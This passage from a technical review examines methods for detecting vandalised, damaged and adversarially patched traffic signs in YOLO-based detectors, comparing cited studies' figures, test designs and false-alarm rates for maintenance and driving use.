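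The choice of outliers also matters. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) worked with cropped Chinese traffic signs and used either unseen signs or non-signs as outliers. Training on non-signs helped the model detect the same kind of non-sign, so it is doubtful that a network trained on background patches would react to graffiti.

### Results for YOLO

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures for a recent YOLO model. They trained YOLOv8 on PASCAL-VOC, then ran it on images that contained none of its 20 classes, so every detection was wrong. Some images showed objects similar to a known class, such as zebras for a model trained on horses, and others showed dissimilar objects. They set each score's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of the detections of known objects. The table gives the results on COCO images. GEN scores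 a detection by how evenly its probability is spread over the classes.

| Score | Wrong detections missed, similar objects | Wrong detections missed, dissimilar objects | Unknown objects boxed and flagged, similar | Unknown objects boxed and flagged, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 64.0% | 73.7% | 11.0% | 5.7% |
| GEN | 65.0% | 67.2% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Energy | 95.2% | 91.3% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

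A score that flagged 5% of detections at random would miss 95%, so energy was close to useless, possibly because the argument for it relies on a network trained with softmax, whereas YOLOv8 learns a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Softmax confidence did better but still missed about two thirds of the wrong detections. A YOLOv8 model trained on BDD100K street scenes did no better, with softmax confidence missing 77.1% and energy 91.1%.

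The last two columns are lower because they count every labelled unknown object, including those that YOLOv8 did not detect. More than half of the similar objects had no matching box, so no score could flag them. The same would be true of a stop sign successfully hidden from the detector. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the detection threshold so that there are more boxes to score, though this would also produce more false boxes.

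Errors in the test images are unlikely to explain these results. Wu and colleagues found that up to 13% of the supposedly unknown objects in the standard test sets belong to known classes, but Montoya and colleagues had removed such images by hand. The distance scores are more doubtful. Montoya and colleagues' tables show one of them missing only 7.8% of wrong detections for the street-trained YOLOv8, but they also write that scores of this type could not run on YOLOv8 because the network has no features that belong to a single detected object. The 7.8% figure is unreliable until that contradiction is resolved.

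Altered signs would probably be a harder test than zebras. Because they still look like signs, the detector should draw boxes around them more often, but their scores should also be closer to those of unaltered signs.

Studies that do use traffic signs mostly work with cropped images and easy outliers. The best method in *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) separated German signs from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 99.9%, from everyday photographs with 91.5% and from random noise with 77.0%. An altered sign resembles an intact one far more than digits, photographs or noise do.

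A more promising approach for signs is to check whether separate predictions agree. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) trained one network to predict a German sign's class, another its shape and a third its colour. If the first network classifies a sign as a stop sign and the second classifies it as round, the predictions break a known rule and the sign gets an abnormal score. The simplest version reached an AUROC above 86%. A sticker that changes only the predicted class would produce such a contradiction, unless the wrong class has the same shape and colour as the right one, as when one speed limit is mistaken for another.

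### Redrawing the sign

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a small code and then redraws the image from that code. If it was trained only on intact signs, it should redraw graffiti badly, so the difference between the two images can serve as a damage score. Ersü's (2023) master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Automatic Visual Traffic Sign Damage Detection Using Deep Learning Algorithms*, combined this method with YOLO. YOLO finds and crops the sign, and an autoencoder trained on German signs redraws it at 48 × 48 pixels.

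Ersü tried four ways to measure the difference and preferred two. The root mean squared error (RMSE) compares the images pixel by pixel:

RMSE = √( mean of (original − redrawn)² )

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure. For images x and y with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_xy, it is

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

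where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. This formula gives 1 for identical images, but the thesis reports the results on a reversed scale where 0 is a perfect match, and the figures below do the same. The other two measures were the mean absolute difference and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is another way of expressing the squared error.

Ersü first trained 43 autoencoders, one for each sign class. An intact no-entry sign had an anomaly score of 0.158, a bent one with a white square on it 0.671, and one covered in stickers 0.934. Loading a different model for each class slowed the system to 2.57 frames per second, so Ersü replaced them with a single model for all classes, which ran at 26.4 frames per second. The single model sometimes reconstructed a badly damaged sign as a different sign.

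The slower design may have offered some protection against attacks that make YOLO misread a sign, a benefit the thesis does not discuss. Such a misreading would select the wrong class's autoencoder, and the bad match could be enough to flag the sign. When Ersü redrew one no-entry sign with the autoencoders for four other classes, the score rose from 0.176 to between 0.81 and 0.85. This is only one image, but it suggests that the faster version gave up some of that protection.

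Intact signs also differ from their redrawn versions, and the difference varies by class. Ersü therefore concluded that each class needs its own threshold, and calculated candidates at 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the mean for intact signs. To simulate damage, Ersü printed between one and five random characters on the test images. The table compares the average SSIM scores with the highest candidate threshold.

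| Sign | Intact, mean | Mean + 2 standard deviations | One character | Two characters | Three characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 0.119 | 0.245 | 0.237 | 0.343 | 0.423 |
| No overtaking | 0.120 | 0.267 | 0.217 | 0.309 | 0.386 |
| Stop | 0.183 | 0.372 | 0.287 | 0.365 | 0.433 |
| No entry | 0.176 | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Road construction | 0.226 | 0.417 | 0.309 | 0.382 | 0.454 |
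| Keep left | 0.187 | 0.336 | 0.282 | 0.366 | 0.428 |

With one character, the average is below the threshold for all six signs, so the system would probably miss most damage of that size. Stop and road construction signs stay below it even with two characters. A threshold of one standard deviation would catch more, since the one-character average exceeds it for every sign except road construction. But if the scores of intact signs are normally distributed, the system would also flag about 16% of them, compared with about 2% at two standard deviations.

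The thesis gives a few examples of real damaged signs but no detection rate for them, and Ersü recommends testing this in further work. In the conclusion, Ersü suggests 0.6 for SSIM and 0.5 for RMSE as example thresholds, but these do not fit the thesis's own measurements. With five characters, the average RMSE was at most 0.179, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing.

The method reacts to how much of the picture has changed, so it works better on heavy graffiti than on optimised attacks. If a single printed character usually stays below the threshold, Ji and colleagues' thin, colour-matched ring probably would too.

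### Comparing a sign with an earlier photograph

An autoencoder has to estimate what the intact sign looked like, but road authorities often have a photograph of it. For *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected 970 pairs of images from National Highways, which runs England's main roads. Each pair shows the same sign undamaged and at a later inspection. The team labelled eight kinds of defect, including tilted posts, dirt and ageing. They labelled only 20 signs "vandalised", compared with 184 with a detached or insecure face.

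The best system was Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images together with written instructions, but it needed some damaged examples. Without training on the task, it called almost every sign defective and scored close to zero on F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. After training with at least one example per class, its F1 for whether a sign had any defect was 0.905, and with eight it was 0.940.

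The earlier photograph accounted for less than half of this. The same model, trained on the same images but given only the inspection photograph, scored 0.009 to 0.031 lower. Adding the earlier photograph did not consistently improve simpler systems that compared numerical summaries of the two images.

The F1 figures may also overstate how well the models perform. F1 here appears to measure how well a model recognises intact signs, since a model that calls every sign defective could not otherwise score near zero. About 60% of the signs were intact, so a model that called every sign intact would already reach about 0.75. Naming the type of defect was harder, and the best average F1 was 0.601. Mok and colleagues give no separate result for vandalism, and a result based on 20 examples would have been very uncertain.

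The photographs came from inspections, and a vehicle would first have to find the sign and retrieve the right earlier picture. One advantage of the comparison over the other methods is that it need not flag a sign that has always looked odd.

### Unusual signs that nobody has attacked

All these scores measure how unusual a sign looks, and most unusual signs are not the work of an attacker. Snow, low sun, a dirty lens or a new sign design can all raise the score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the camera's settings when the score was high, which improved YOLOv4's accuracy by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. A normal score does not prove that a sign is safe, because an adaptive attack can be designed to produce one. *HALO* (2025) is one of several attempts to make such scores more robust.

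The scores are therefore better suited to road maintenance than to driving. A maintenance system can send the most unusual photographs to an inspector, who can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds and doesn't need to know whether rust or vandalism caused the damage. A vehicle has to decide within seconds whether to trust the sign, and a false alarm may make it brake unnecessarily.

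## Training a detector to recognise damaged and vandalised signs

A designer who has photographs of damaged signs can train a detector on them to recognise graffiti, rust and bent plates, instead of scoring how unusual a sign looks. Several groups have built such systems, mostly for road maintenance. Their reported scores vary widely, and some of the highest come from tests that were probably too easy.

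### Three ways to add a damage label

The simplest design puts every type of damaged sign in a single class. Chen and Ren (2023) first trained YOLOv5 this way in *MFL-YOLO*. With no intact signs for comparison, the model learned what signs look like in general and flagged intact ones too. Adding a "normal sign" class greatly reduced these false alarms.

Labelling a defaced stop sign only as "damaged sign" discards the sign's meaning. Even if the detector also has ordinary sign classes, this label trains it to lower the stop-sign score when there is graffiti. It might then give "damaged sign" 0.80 and "stop sign" 0.10, and the vehicle would not register that it has to stop. A detector without the damage class would often have classified the same sign correctly. The loss matters little to a repair crew, who can see from the photograph which sign it is.

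Separate detectors for sign type and damage avoid the problem. In *Benchmarking Computer Vision-Based Approaches to Derive Engineering-Oriented Condition*, Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati (2026) trained five models for the Utah Department of Transportation, one for the type of sign and one for each of four defects. Their type model only distinguishes regulatory, warning and guide signs, but the same arrangement would work with a full list of sign classes. The software would have to match the boxes that different models draw around the same sign.

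Another option is to give every sign class a damaged version, such as "damaged stop sign". The vehicle can treat both versions as a stop sign, so if the detector mistakes a damaged stop sign for an intact one, the vehicle still recognises a stop sign but misses the damage. Finding enough examples is difficult. With 43 types of sign and 100 examples of each, the designer would need 4,300 photographs of damaged signs, with as many of each rare type as of each common one.

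Real collections are much smaller. Chen and Ren had 503 damaged signs of 35 types, an average of 14 per type, and Mok and colleagues had only 20 vandalised signs. For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues collected 5,746 photographs of 26 types of sign, some fully visible and some partly hidden by branches, billboards and other objects. They had 1,243 images of the most common hidden sign but only 7 of the rarest, and they used 12 of the types and added pictures from a public collection.

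Chen and Ren enlarged their training set partly by flipping images, which does no harm when the only label is "damaged". But a flipped "turn left" sign shows a right turn, so a designer who also needs the sign's class cannot flip every image.

In the third design, YOLO finds the sign and gives its class, then a condition classifier labels the cropped sign as damaged or undamaged. A sign flagged as damaged keeps its class. One condition classifier can serve all types of sign, so the designer can pool their damaged examples for training. The crop can also come from the original photograph at full resolution, which should help with small stickers because YOLO usually shrinks the whole scene first, often to 640 pixels.

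YOLO still has to detect and classify the damaged sign. Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained YOLO11x on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. Its accuracy was 95% on visible signs but 64% on partly hidden ones, and it did worst when more than 50% to 60% of the sign was covered. YOLO's training data should therefore also include damaged signs, labelled with their ordinary class. Simulated damage was only a partial substitute for real examples. Models trained on signs with squares, stripes and other objects pasted over them reached 55% to 82% accuracy on real signs that were partly hidden.

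*AI Driven Road Maintenance Inspection* (2021) describes a variant that compares the crop with stored pictures of undamaged signs of the same type. It also measures the angle of the pole to find leaning signs. As with Ersü's separate autoencoders, a sign might be flagged just because YOLO misclassifies it.

### Results from two-step systems

Merolla, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Road Safety*, built a two-step system for the Italian region of Molise. They trained YOLOv8x on a public collection of street photographs and used it to crop signs from dashcam video. They labelled a crop as damaged if the sign was bent or rusty or had graffiti or stickers on it, which gave them 203 damaged signs and 46 undamaged ones. They then trained a small classifier on 80% of the crops, and it was right on 81% of the rest. Always answering "damaged" would have scored about the same, since 81.5%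 of all the crops were damaged, so the result doesn't show that the classifier had learned to recognise damage.

The project later collected far more pictures. *Improving Road Safety with AI* (2025) lists 6,025 damaged and 34,315 undamaged signs, plus 18,000 pictures of damaged signs made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose to about 90%, a modest improvement on the 85% that always answering "undamaged" would score without the generated images. The paper leaves unclear whether the validation images included generated ones. If they did, the improvement would be larger, but accuracy would also partly measure how well the classifier recognises artificial damage.

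In both papers, YOLOv8x had a recall of about 80% for signs. If that holds on the road, about one sign in five would never reach the condition classifier.

In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words, instead of a yes-or-no classifier. They fine-tuned three of these models to describe a sign's legibility, colour, surface and surroundings in five words each. Their dataset had 647 undamaged and 706 damaged signs, but only 89 of the damaged ones were their own photographs. Another 317 came from a public dataset, and the team made the other 300 by adding effects such as graffiti, fading, dents and motion blur to pictures of signs in good condition.

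The two best models scored 0.67 to 0.76 for how closely their words matched the annotators' in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are weak evidence of how many damaged signs the models would catch, since opposites such as "clear" and "unclear" can count as fairly similar in such comparisons. The team also ran the whole system on 462 signs, using a laser scanner to estimate how well each one reflected headlights. The system marked 68 for immediate replacement, all because of poor reflectivity according to the paper, so this trial provides no evidence that the system can find graffiti or stickers.

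### Results from detectors trained on damage

In a master's thesis at the University of Genoa, *Streamlined Road Sign Maintenance System Using AI and Computer Vision*, Noueihed (2024) trained YOLOv8 to find signs and classify them as damaged or undamaged, with particular attention to stickers and graffiti that obscure the sign's content. The dataset had more than 3,800 images from various sources. The abstract reports high precision and recall but gives no figures, so the results cannot be compared with those of the other systems.

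Chen and Ren changed how YOLOv5 learns. The model makes its predictions from three feature maps, a low-level one with fine detail, a high-level one with more abstract content, and one in between. In the unmodified model, all three responded mainly to the centre of the sign, although the damage was often near the edge. Chen and Ren therefore added a term to the training error:

L_div = 4 · Sim(low, high) − 0.5 · Sim(low, middle) − 0.5 · Sim(middle, high)

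Sim measures the similarity of two maps on a scale from 0 to 1. Because training reduces the total error, the term makes the low-level and high-level maps less alike while keeping the middle map similar to both. Adding this term raised mAP from 88.5% to 92.8%. Another term, which compares damaged signs directly with intact ones, raised mAP further to 93.3%.

Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati reported much lower scores when they compared YOLO11 with RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, using photographs taken from a survey vehicle on Utah highways. The table gives F1 scores for test images not used in training or tuning.

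| Defect | YOLO11 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | 67% | 50% |
| Peeling | 68% | 68% |
| Missing letters or symbols | 20% | 24% |

The score for peeling overstates how well RT-DETR recognises it. The model found every peeling sign, but 48% of its peeling flags were wrong. More than half of the signs in the dataset were peeling, so a model that flagged every sign could do about as well. A fourth defect, broken signs, had only three examples in the test set, too few for a meaningful score. The study had no graffiti or sticker class.

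Unclear labels were part of the problem. Some signs with peeling letters had the label "fading", and peeling looks much like missing lettering. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati concluded that data quality and label definitions mattered more than the choice of model.

### Were the test images really new?

Most of these systems were tested on images from the same pool as their training images. The table shows what each test used.

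| System | Damaged examples | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ren | 503, enlarged to 2,165 | Split not described |
| Merolla and colleagues | 203 | 20% of the same crops |
| *Improving Road Safety with AI* | 6,025, plus 18,000 generated | 20% of the same collection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 706, including 300 made by augmentation | 30% of the same pool |
| Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati | 191 faded and 178 with missing letters in training, before augmentation | Separate images from the same road survey |

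One danger is that the same sign appears in both the training and test sets. Chen and Ren made about four images from each damaged sign. If they split the images after making these copies, the model could have recognised signs it had already seen. Merolla and colleagues took their crops from video, where neighbouring frames usually show the same sign. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati reduced this risk by augmenting only the training images.

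The damaged and intact signs may also come from different cameras. Chen and Ren obtained their damaged signs from a company in Guangdong and their intact ones from two public datasets and the web. A model could partly tell the two groups apart by sharpness or image compression. Zhang and colleagues took all their photographs of undamaged signs with their own camera but got 317 of damaged signs from elsewhere. In two of their published examples from the public dataset, the model described the sign as blurred and faded but its surface as intact, so it may have been responding to picture quality. Testing each system on intact signs photographed with the same camera as the damaged ones would be a simple check.

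Validation scores can also be too high, because researchers use them to choose the model and its settings. In the Utah study, both models had an F1 of 75% for fading on the validation images. On the test images, YOLO11 fell to 67% and RT-DETR to 50%, although the team had deliberately included difficult scenes in the test set. Both Molise papers report only validation results.

None of the five studies in the table reports a test against an optimised attack, and Noueihed's abstract doesn't mention one. Their results therefore don't cover cases like those in *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), where small optimised stickers fooled YOLO while leaving most of the sign's symbol uncovered. A condition classifier trained on ordinary stickers might flag these too, but only if YOLO still detected the sign. A separate damage detector searches the whole image, so it might flag a sign that the main detector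 had missed. Both possibilities would need testing, even if the designer added optimised patches to the training data.

### How many flags would be right

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of damaged signs than roads do. About half the signs were damaged in the datasets of Chen and Ren and of Zhang and colleagues. In the inspection data for the four Utah regions, more than 90% of signs were rated "good" and fewer than 2% "poor".

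An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one sign in 500 is altered, and that a detector flags 90% of altered signs and 2% of intact ones. Among 50,000 signs, 100 are altered and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 998 of the 49,900 intact signs. Only 90 of the 1,088 flags are right, or about 8%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

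where p is the share of signs that are altered, r the share of altered signs that the detector flags, and f the false alarm rate. In a test set where half the signs are altered, the same detector would be right in 98% of its flags.

Catching more altered signs would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, which would be only 9% even if the detector caught them all. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%. The share also depends on what counts as altered. If the target were all signs in poor condition, and these made up 2% of all signs, 48% of the flags would be correct with no change to the detector.

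A maintenance crew could work with the 8% figure. At five seconds per photogra, someone could check the 1,088 flagged signs in about an hour and a half, whereas checking all 50,000 would take 69 hours. The crew would find 90 of the 100 altered signs and could look for the other ten in the next survey. The Molise system is designed for this kind of use. It shows damaged signs on a map, with a photograph of each, so workers can check a report before they drive out.

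A vehicle that passed 50 signs an hour and braked whenever its detector flagged a sign as altered would brake for an intact sign about once an hour and for an altered one about once every 11 hours. These figures assume one decision per sign. A detector that examines each sign in dozens of video frames could raise more false alarms if a single flagged frame triggered braking.

Even a correct flag is usually a poor reason to brake, because many vandalised signs are still readable. A vehicle approaching a stop sign with a sticker on it should stop at the junction as usual, which it can do only if the system has kept the sign's class. A flag could still prompt a milder response, such as checking a map before accelerating to a newly detected speed limit.

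## Adding a class for adversarial patches

Photographs of vandalised signs are scarce, but a designer can make any number of adversarial patches by running the attack. The software that pastes each patch onto a training image sets its position, so it can also generate the label. A detector trained on these images treats "patch" as one more class and can detect an object and the patch on it in the same pass. Most of the evidence for this design comes from person detection rather than traffic signs.

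### How Ad-YOLO reports a person and a patch together

In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a patch class to YOLOv2 to protect it against printed patterns that people wear or hold to avoid detection. They call the resulting detector Ad-YOLO.

YOLOv2 describes each candidate box with 5 + n numbers, where n is the number of classes. Ad-YOLO adds one more number for the patch class, so with the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC, each box has 26 numbers instead of 25. Only the last layer's structure changes, so the detector takes almost no extra time to run.

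The class probabilities within one YOLOv2 candidate add up to 1, so one candidate cannot score both "person" and "patch" highly. The model has to use two, for example a tall one for the person and a small one for the patch. YOLOv2 predicts five candidates of different shapes in each grid cell, and Ji and colleagues chose the design because YOLOv2 already detected overlapping objects well. Detecting both may be harder on a sign, because a patch that covers most of the sign's face has nearly the same centre and shape as the sign, so the two could compete for the same candidate.

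The training images came from PASCAL-VOC and from Inria, a collection of pedestrian photographs. Ji and colleagues pasted patches onto people in the Inria images and added a box for each patch to the labels. They kept the person labels, so the model was penalised for missing either the person or the patch.

### Collecting 200 patches

Patches made against a single model tend to look alike, and a detector trained on them might learn only that look. Ji and colleagues therefore alternated between attacking and retraining:

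1. They trained an ordinary YOLOv2 model and ran the attack on it to make patches.
2. They pasted those patches onto the Inria images and retrained YOLOv2 on them, without a patch class.
3. They repeated this until they had four models, the original and three retrained ones.
4. They attacked each model five times, starting from a different pattern each time, and saved ten patches at equal intervals during each of the 20 runs.

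This gave 200 patches. Patches made against different models looked very different. Ji and colleagues used 160 to train Ad-YOLO and held out the other 40 for testing.

The paper does not explain how the 40 were chosen. If the choice was random, nearly every test patch would have had very similar patches in the training set, saved a little earlier or later in the same run. Holding out whole runs, or all the patches made against one model, would have been a stricter test.

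### What the patch class gained

Adding the extra class reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, with mAP on PASCAL-VOC falling from 73.05% to 72.35%. Accuracy on individual classes changed more, ranging from a loss of 3.2 points for chairs to a gain of 3.7 points for trains.

On Inria images with patches, Ad-YOLO's AP for persons was 79.70% when it had trained on both the people and the patches, and 77.82% when both were new. Its AP for the held-out patches was 83.91%. The person score is more useful for judging the defence. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared many defences and found that AP for the attacked object was a better guide to how well a defence worked than accuracy at detecting patches.

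Ji and colleagues also compared Ad-YOLO with the three retrained models from their patch collection. The retraining was a form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked images with the usual labels and so learns to detect the object despite the attack. The table gives AP for persons, and its last column shows each model's AP against a patch made to attack that model.

| Model | No attack | Patch made against the model |
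|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 88.03% | 33.93% |
| Adversarial training, round 1 | 86.44% | 58.62% |
| Adversarial training, round 2 | 87.45% | 56.38% |
| Adversarial training, round 3 | 87.00% | 61.65% |
| Ad-YOLO | 86.58% | 80.31% |

The patch label may not account for all of Ad-YOLO's lead of almost 19 points over the best retrained model. Ad-YOLO was trained on patches made against all four models, while the round 1 model was trained only on patches made against the original YOLOv2. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the same 160 patches without the extra class, which would have shown how much the label contributed.

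Adversarial training has also improved since 2021. *PBCAT* (2025) combines small patches with faint changes to the whole image during training. Against one recent attack, it reports detection accuracy 29.7% higher than that of earlier defences.

Ji and colleagues argue that Ad-YOLO needs no more computing power than normal training, but this leaves out the patch collection. Each attack run took one day on one GPU, and each retrained model took four days on four GPUs, so the 20 runs and three retrained models took about 68 GPU-days in total.

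They also printed some of the held-out patches and filmed people wearing them in two settings. In the published pictures, YOLOv2 misses the people and Ad-YOLO detects both the people and the patches. The paper gives no detection rates for this test.

### What the "white-box" test measured

The 80.31% comes from a test that Ji and colleagues call white-box. The attack was one that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, had designed to hide people from YOLOv2. It looks for the patch that minimises

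J = α · J_nps + β · J_tv + J_obj

J_nps is high for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, J_tv is high for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and α and β set their weights. J_obj is the score that the attacker wants to lower, and Thys and colleagues had tried three choices for it. The detector found 26% of people when the patch lowered objectness, 39% when it lowered the product of objectness and class score, and 78% when it lowered the class score alone. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%. Ji and colleagues therefore used objectness.

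The formula has no term for the patch class, so it doesn't specifically favour patches that avoid the flag. The effect on the flag is still hard to predict, because Ad-YOLO treats the patch as an object with its own objectness score. Thys and colleagues define J_obj as the highest objectness anywhere in the image. If the patch's box scores 0.90 and the person's box 0.80, the search works on the patch's box, and the person's score has no influence until the patch's falls below 0.80. If Ji and colleagues used that definition unchanged, their search may have worked on the wrong box much of the time. They describe the term as the probability of detecting a person, which would avoid the problem, but they don't explain how they separated people from patches.

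The results also suggest that the search went badly. AP for persons was 80.31% with the patch optimised against Ad-YOLO and 77.82% with the held-out patches, none of which was made against Ad-YOLO. The optimised patch should have lowered AP more. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the paper shows only one patch per model for the white-box test. But an attacker could at least have used one of the held-out patches, so 80.31% overestimates how well Ad-YOLO would do against the best available attack.

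The paper also doesn't report how often Ad-YOLO flagged the patch made against it in the white-box attack. The 83.91% AP for patches comes from the held-out set.

A fully adaptive attack would have added the patch-class score to its loss. J. Zheng et al. found that adaptive attacks can get past many existing defences.

### APRICOT and the random-noise control

Two years before Ad-YOLO, a team at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, trained a detector to find patches and tested it on real photographs. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten everyday objects and three detectors. These were appearing attacks, meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. None targeted road signs. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches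 in public places with their phones.

Many of the patches worked less well when printed. When the team pasted patches made against Faster R-CNN into images, the same detector reported the intended object in 50% of cases and some object in 89%. In photographs of the printed patches, these figures fell to 17% and 43%. The printed patches usually filled only about 2% of the picture, which probably explains part of the drop.

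For the defence, the team pasted other patches onto COCO images and trained Faster R-CNN to find them. Some versions learned only the patch class, while others also learned the COCO objects. As a control, the team trained others on squares and other shapes filled with random noise, which had never fooled any detector. The table gives AP for the patches in the real photographs, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

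| Patches used in training | Model learned patches and objects | Model learned patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial patches | 94.3% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial patches of varied strength | 93.7% | 61.5% |
| Random noise | 93.6% | 47.8% |

Learning the ordinary objects helped a great deal, probably because the model then had a better label for things that only resembled patches. This result supports putting the patch class in the main detector, as Ad-YOLO does.

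The noise control is more troubling, because a model that had never seen an adversarial patch found them almost as well as one trained on hundreds. It must have relied on shape, colour and strong texture rather than on anything that makes a patch harmful. Most of its confident false alarms were colourful, heavily textured objects. On a street, such a model might flag posters and bright stickers, and it could miss naturalistic patches or patterns that match the sign's own colours. Braunegg and colleagues warned that attackers could probably evade the detector by making patches look more like natural scenes or by optimising against the detector itself.

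The scores are also weak evidence about false alarms in daily use, since every APRICOT photograph contains a patch. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, used the collection to test how well YOLO11 and RT-DETR detect objects when patches are present, but did not test whether the detectors can flag the patches.

### Patch classes on traffic signs

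IYOLO-TS applies the idea to signs. It is a YOLOv2 model for 11 types of American sign, and it has an attacked version of every type instead of a single patch class, so each box has 5 + 11 + 11 = 27 numbers. The classes for damaged signs described earlier are arranged the same way, but software can generate the examples of attacked signs.

The developers made the attacked signs with RP2, the early sticker attack, and 50 masks that limited where the pattern could go. The masks varied in size, number, shape and position to imitate real stickers, and left part of each sign's design visible. This produced 3,000 attacked images for each type of sign. The developers then drew 200 images at random for each class and set aside 20% for testing.

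IYOLO-TS reached an mAP of 97.75% on clean signs, 1.25 points below plain YOLOv2, and 98.12% on attacked signs. In one example, YOLOv2 classified an altered "added lane" sign as a merge sign, while IYOLO-TS classified it correctly and marked it as attacked.

These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. If 50 masks produced 3,000 images per type, there were only about 60 original pictures of each type, each used 50 times. A random split would put the same picture in both the training and test sets with different patterns on it. All the patterns also came from one attack method, RP2, so the model could have learned to recognise the look of that method's patterns, much as the MITRE detector learned to recognise strong texture. There was no control with plain black or white stickers in the same positions, which would have shown whether the model was reacting to an attack or to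 any covering.

The developers also ran RP2 against IYOLO-TS. AP stayed above 94% for nine types of sign and was about 90% for the other two. They don't specify which wrong class RP2 aimed for, and the difficulty of the test depends on it. If the target was an ordinary merge sign, the attack had to keep the model from reporting any of the 11 attacked classes, so it also had to defeat the flag. If "attacked merge sign" counted as a success, the vehicle would still have received a warning when the attack succeeded. Neither version tests a hiding attack, because RP2 aims for a wrong class.

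A few published photographs show printed patterns on real signs producing the expected results, but again there are no detection rates. The developers acknowledge that damage and obstruction on real roads go far beyond what they could simulate.

Later work has not filled this gap. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, added a patch class to YOLOv5x, but for following vehicles rather than reading signs. They trained the model on 80 patches, each covering 30% of the target's box. In a simulator, its AP for attacked targets was 71.44%, compared with 8.76% for undefended YOLOv5s. Part of that difference may come from the base model, since YOLOv5x is much larger than YOLOv5s. They call their attack "adaptive", but only because the patch moves and changes size with the target. They also report that the model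 failed to detect patches made from other image collections, as one would expect if a patch class learns a particular look.

*SSIM-based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024) tests signs on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, but its method redraws the image to remove the patch before detection, so the vehicle gets a cleaner image but no warning that there was a patch. A more convincing test of a patch class would use the thousands of street scenes in *REAP*, with patches from attack methods not used in the detector's training.

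### What a patch box tells the vehicle

When the detector reports both a sign and a patch on it, the vehicle keeps the sign's class and can respond as it would to a damage flag. The patch box is most useful when that class is wrong, as in the earlier example, where the detector misread a stop sign as a speed limit and its confidence of 0.72 did not indicate the error.

The software has to match each patch to a sign, and IoU is a poor measure for this. If a 20 × 20 pixel patch lies entirely inside a sign's 60 × 60 pixel box, the IoU is 400 / 3,600, or about 0.11, which would normally count as no match. The share of the patch's box that lies inside the sign's box is a better measure, and here it is 100%.

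When the patch's box covers nearly all of the sign's box, the two boxes alone cannot show whether there is a real sign underneath. The detector may have read the pattern itself as a stop sign, as in an appearing attack, or the patch may be a full printed overlay on a real stop sign.

Patches are also harder to detect than signs because they are smaller. A patch one third as wide as the sign spans only one third as many pixels across, so an approaching vehicle will often classify the sign, rightly or wrongly, well before it can detect the patch. Ad-YOLO's results are little help here because its patches were on people's chests, usually much closer to the camera than a road sign is when a driver first needs to react.

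A detector with a separate patch class can report a patch even when it misses the sign, which methods that score or label the sign's box cannot do. If a sticker hides the sign from the detector, as in the earlier example with a confidence of 0.19, the patch's own box can still pass the threshold. IYOLO-TS lacks this advantage because it puts the sign's type and the warning in the same box, so an attack that lowers that box's objectness removes both.

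Detecting a patch still wouldn't show which sign it was hiding, or whether there was a sign at all. A patch on a shop window or a jacket would produce the same output, and the MITRE results suggest that a harmless poster might too. Ignoring every patch that doesn't overlap a detected sign could remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the warning for a hidden sign, which has no detection box. A less drastic rule would keep the warning for a patch without a detected sign if a map or an earlier video frame shows a sign in the same place.

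## How the choice of altered training examples limits what is caught

A patch class learns from the patches its designers put into the training images. Ad-YOLO was tested on patches made in much the same way as its training patches, so the results are weak evidence about patches made by other methods. The benchmark by Zheng et al. tests Ad-YOLO and ten other defences on the same large set of patches. It covers person detection, and no comparison of this size exists for traffic signs.

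### The benchmark's design

Zheng et al. took their images from Inria and COCO. For hiding attacks, they pasted a patch onto every labelled person in 1,000 photographs of people. For appearing attacks, they used photographs without people. With 94 patches, this gave 94,000 images.

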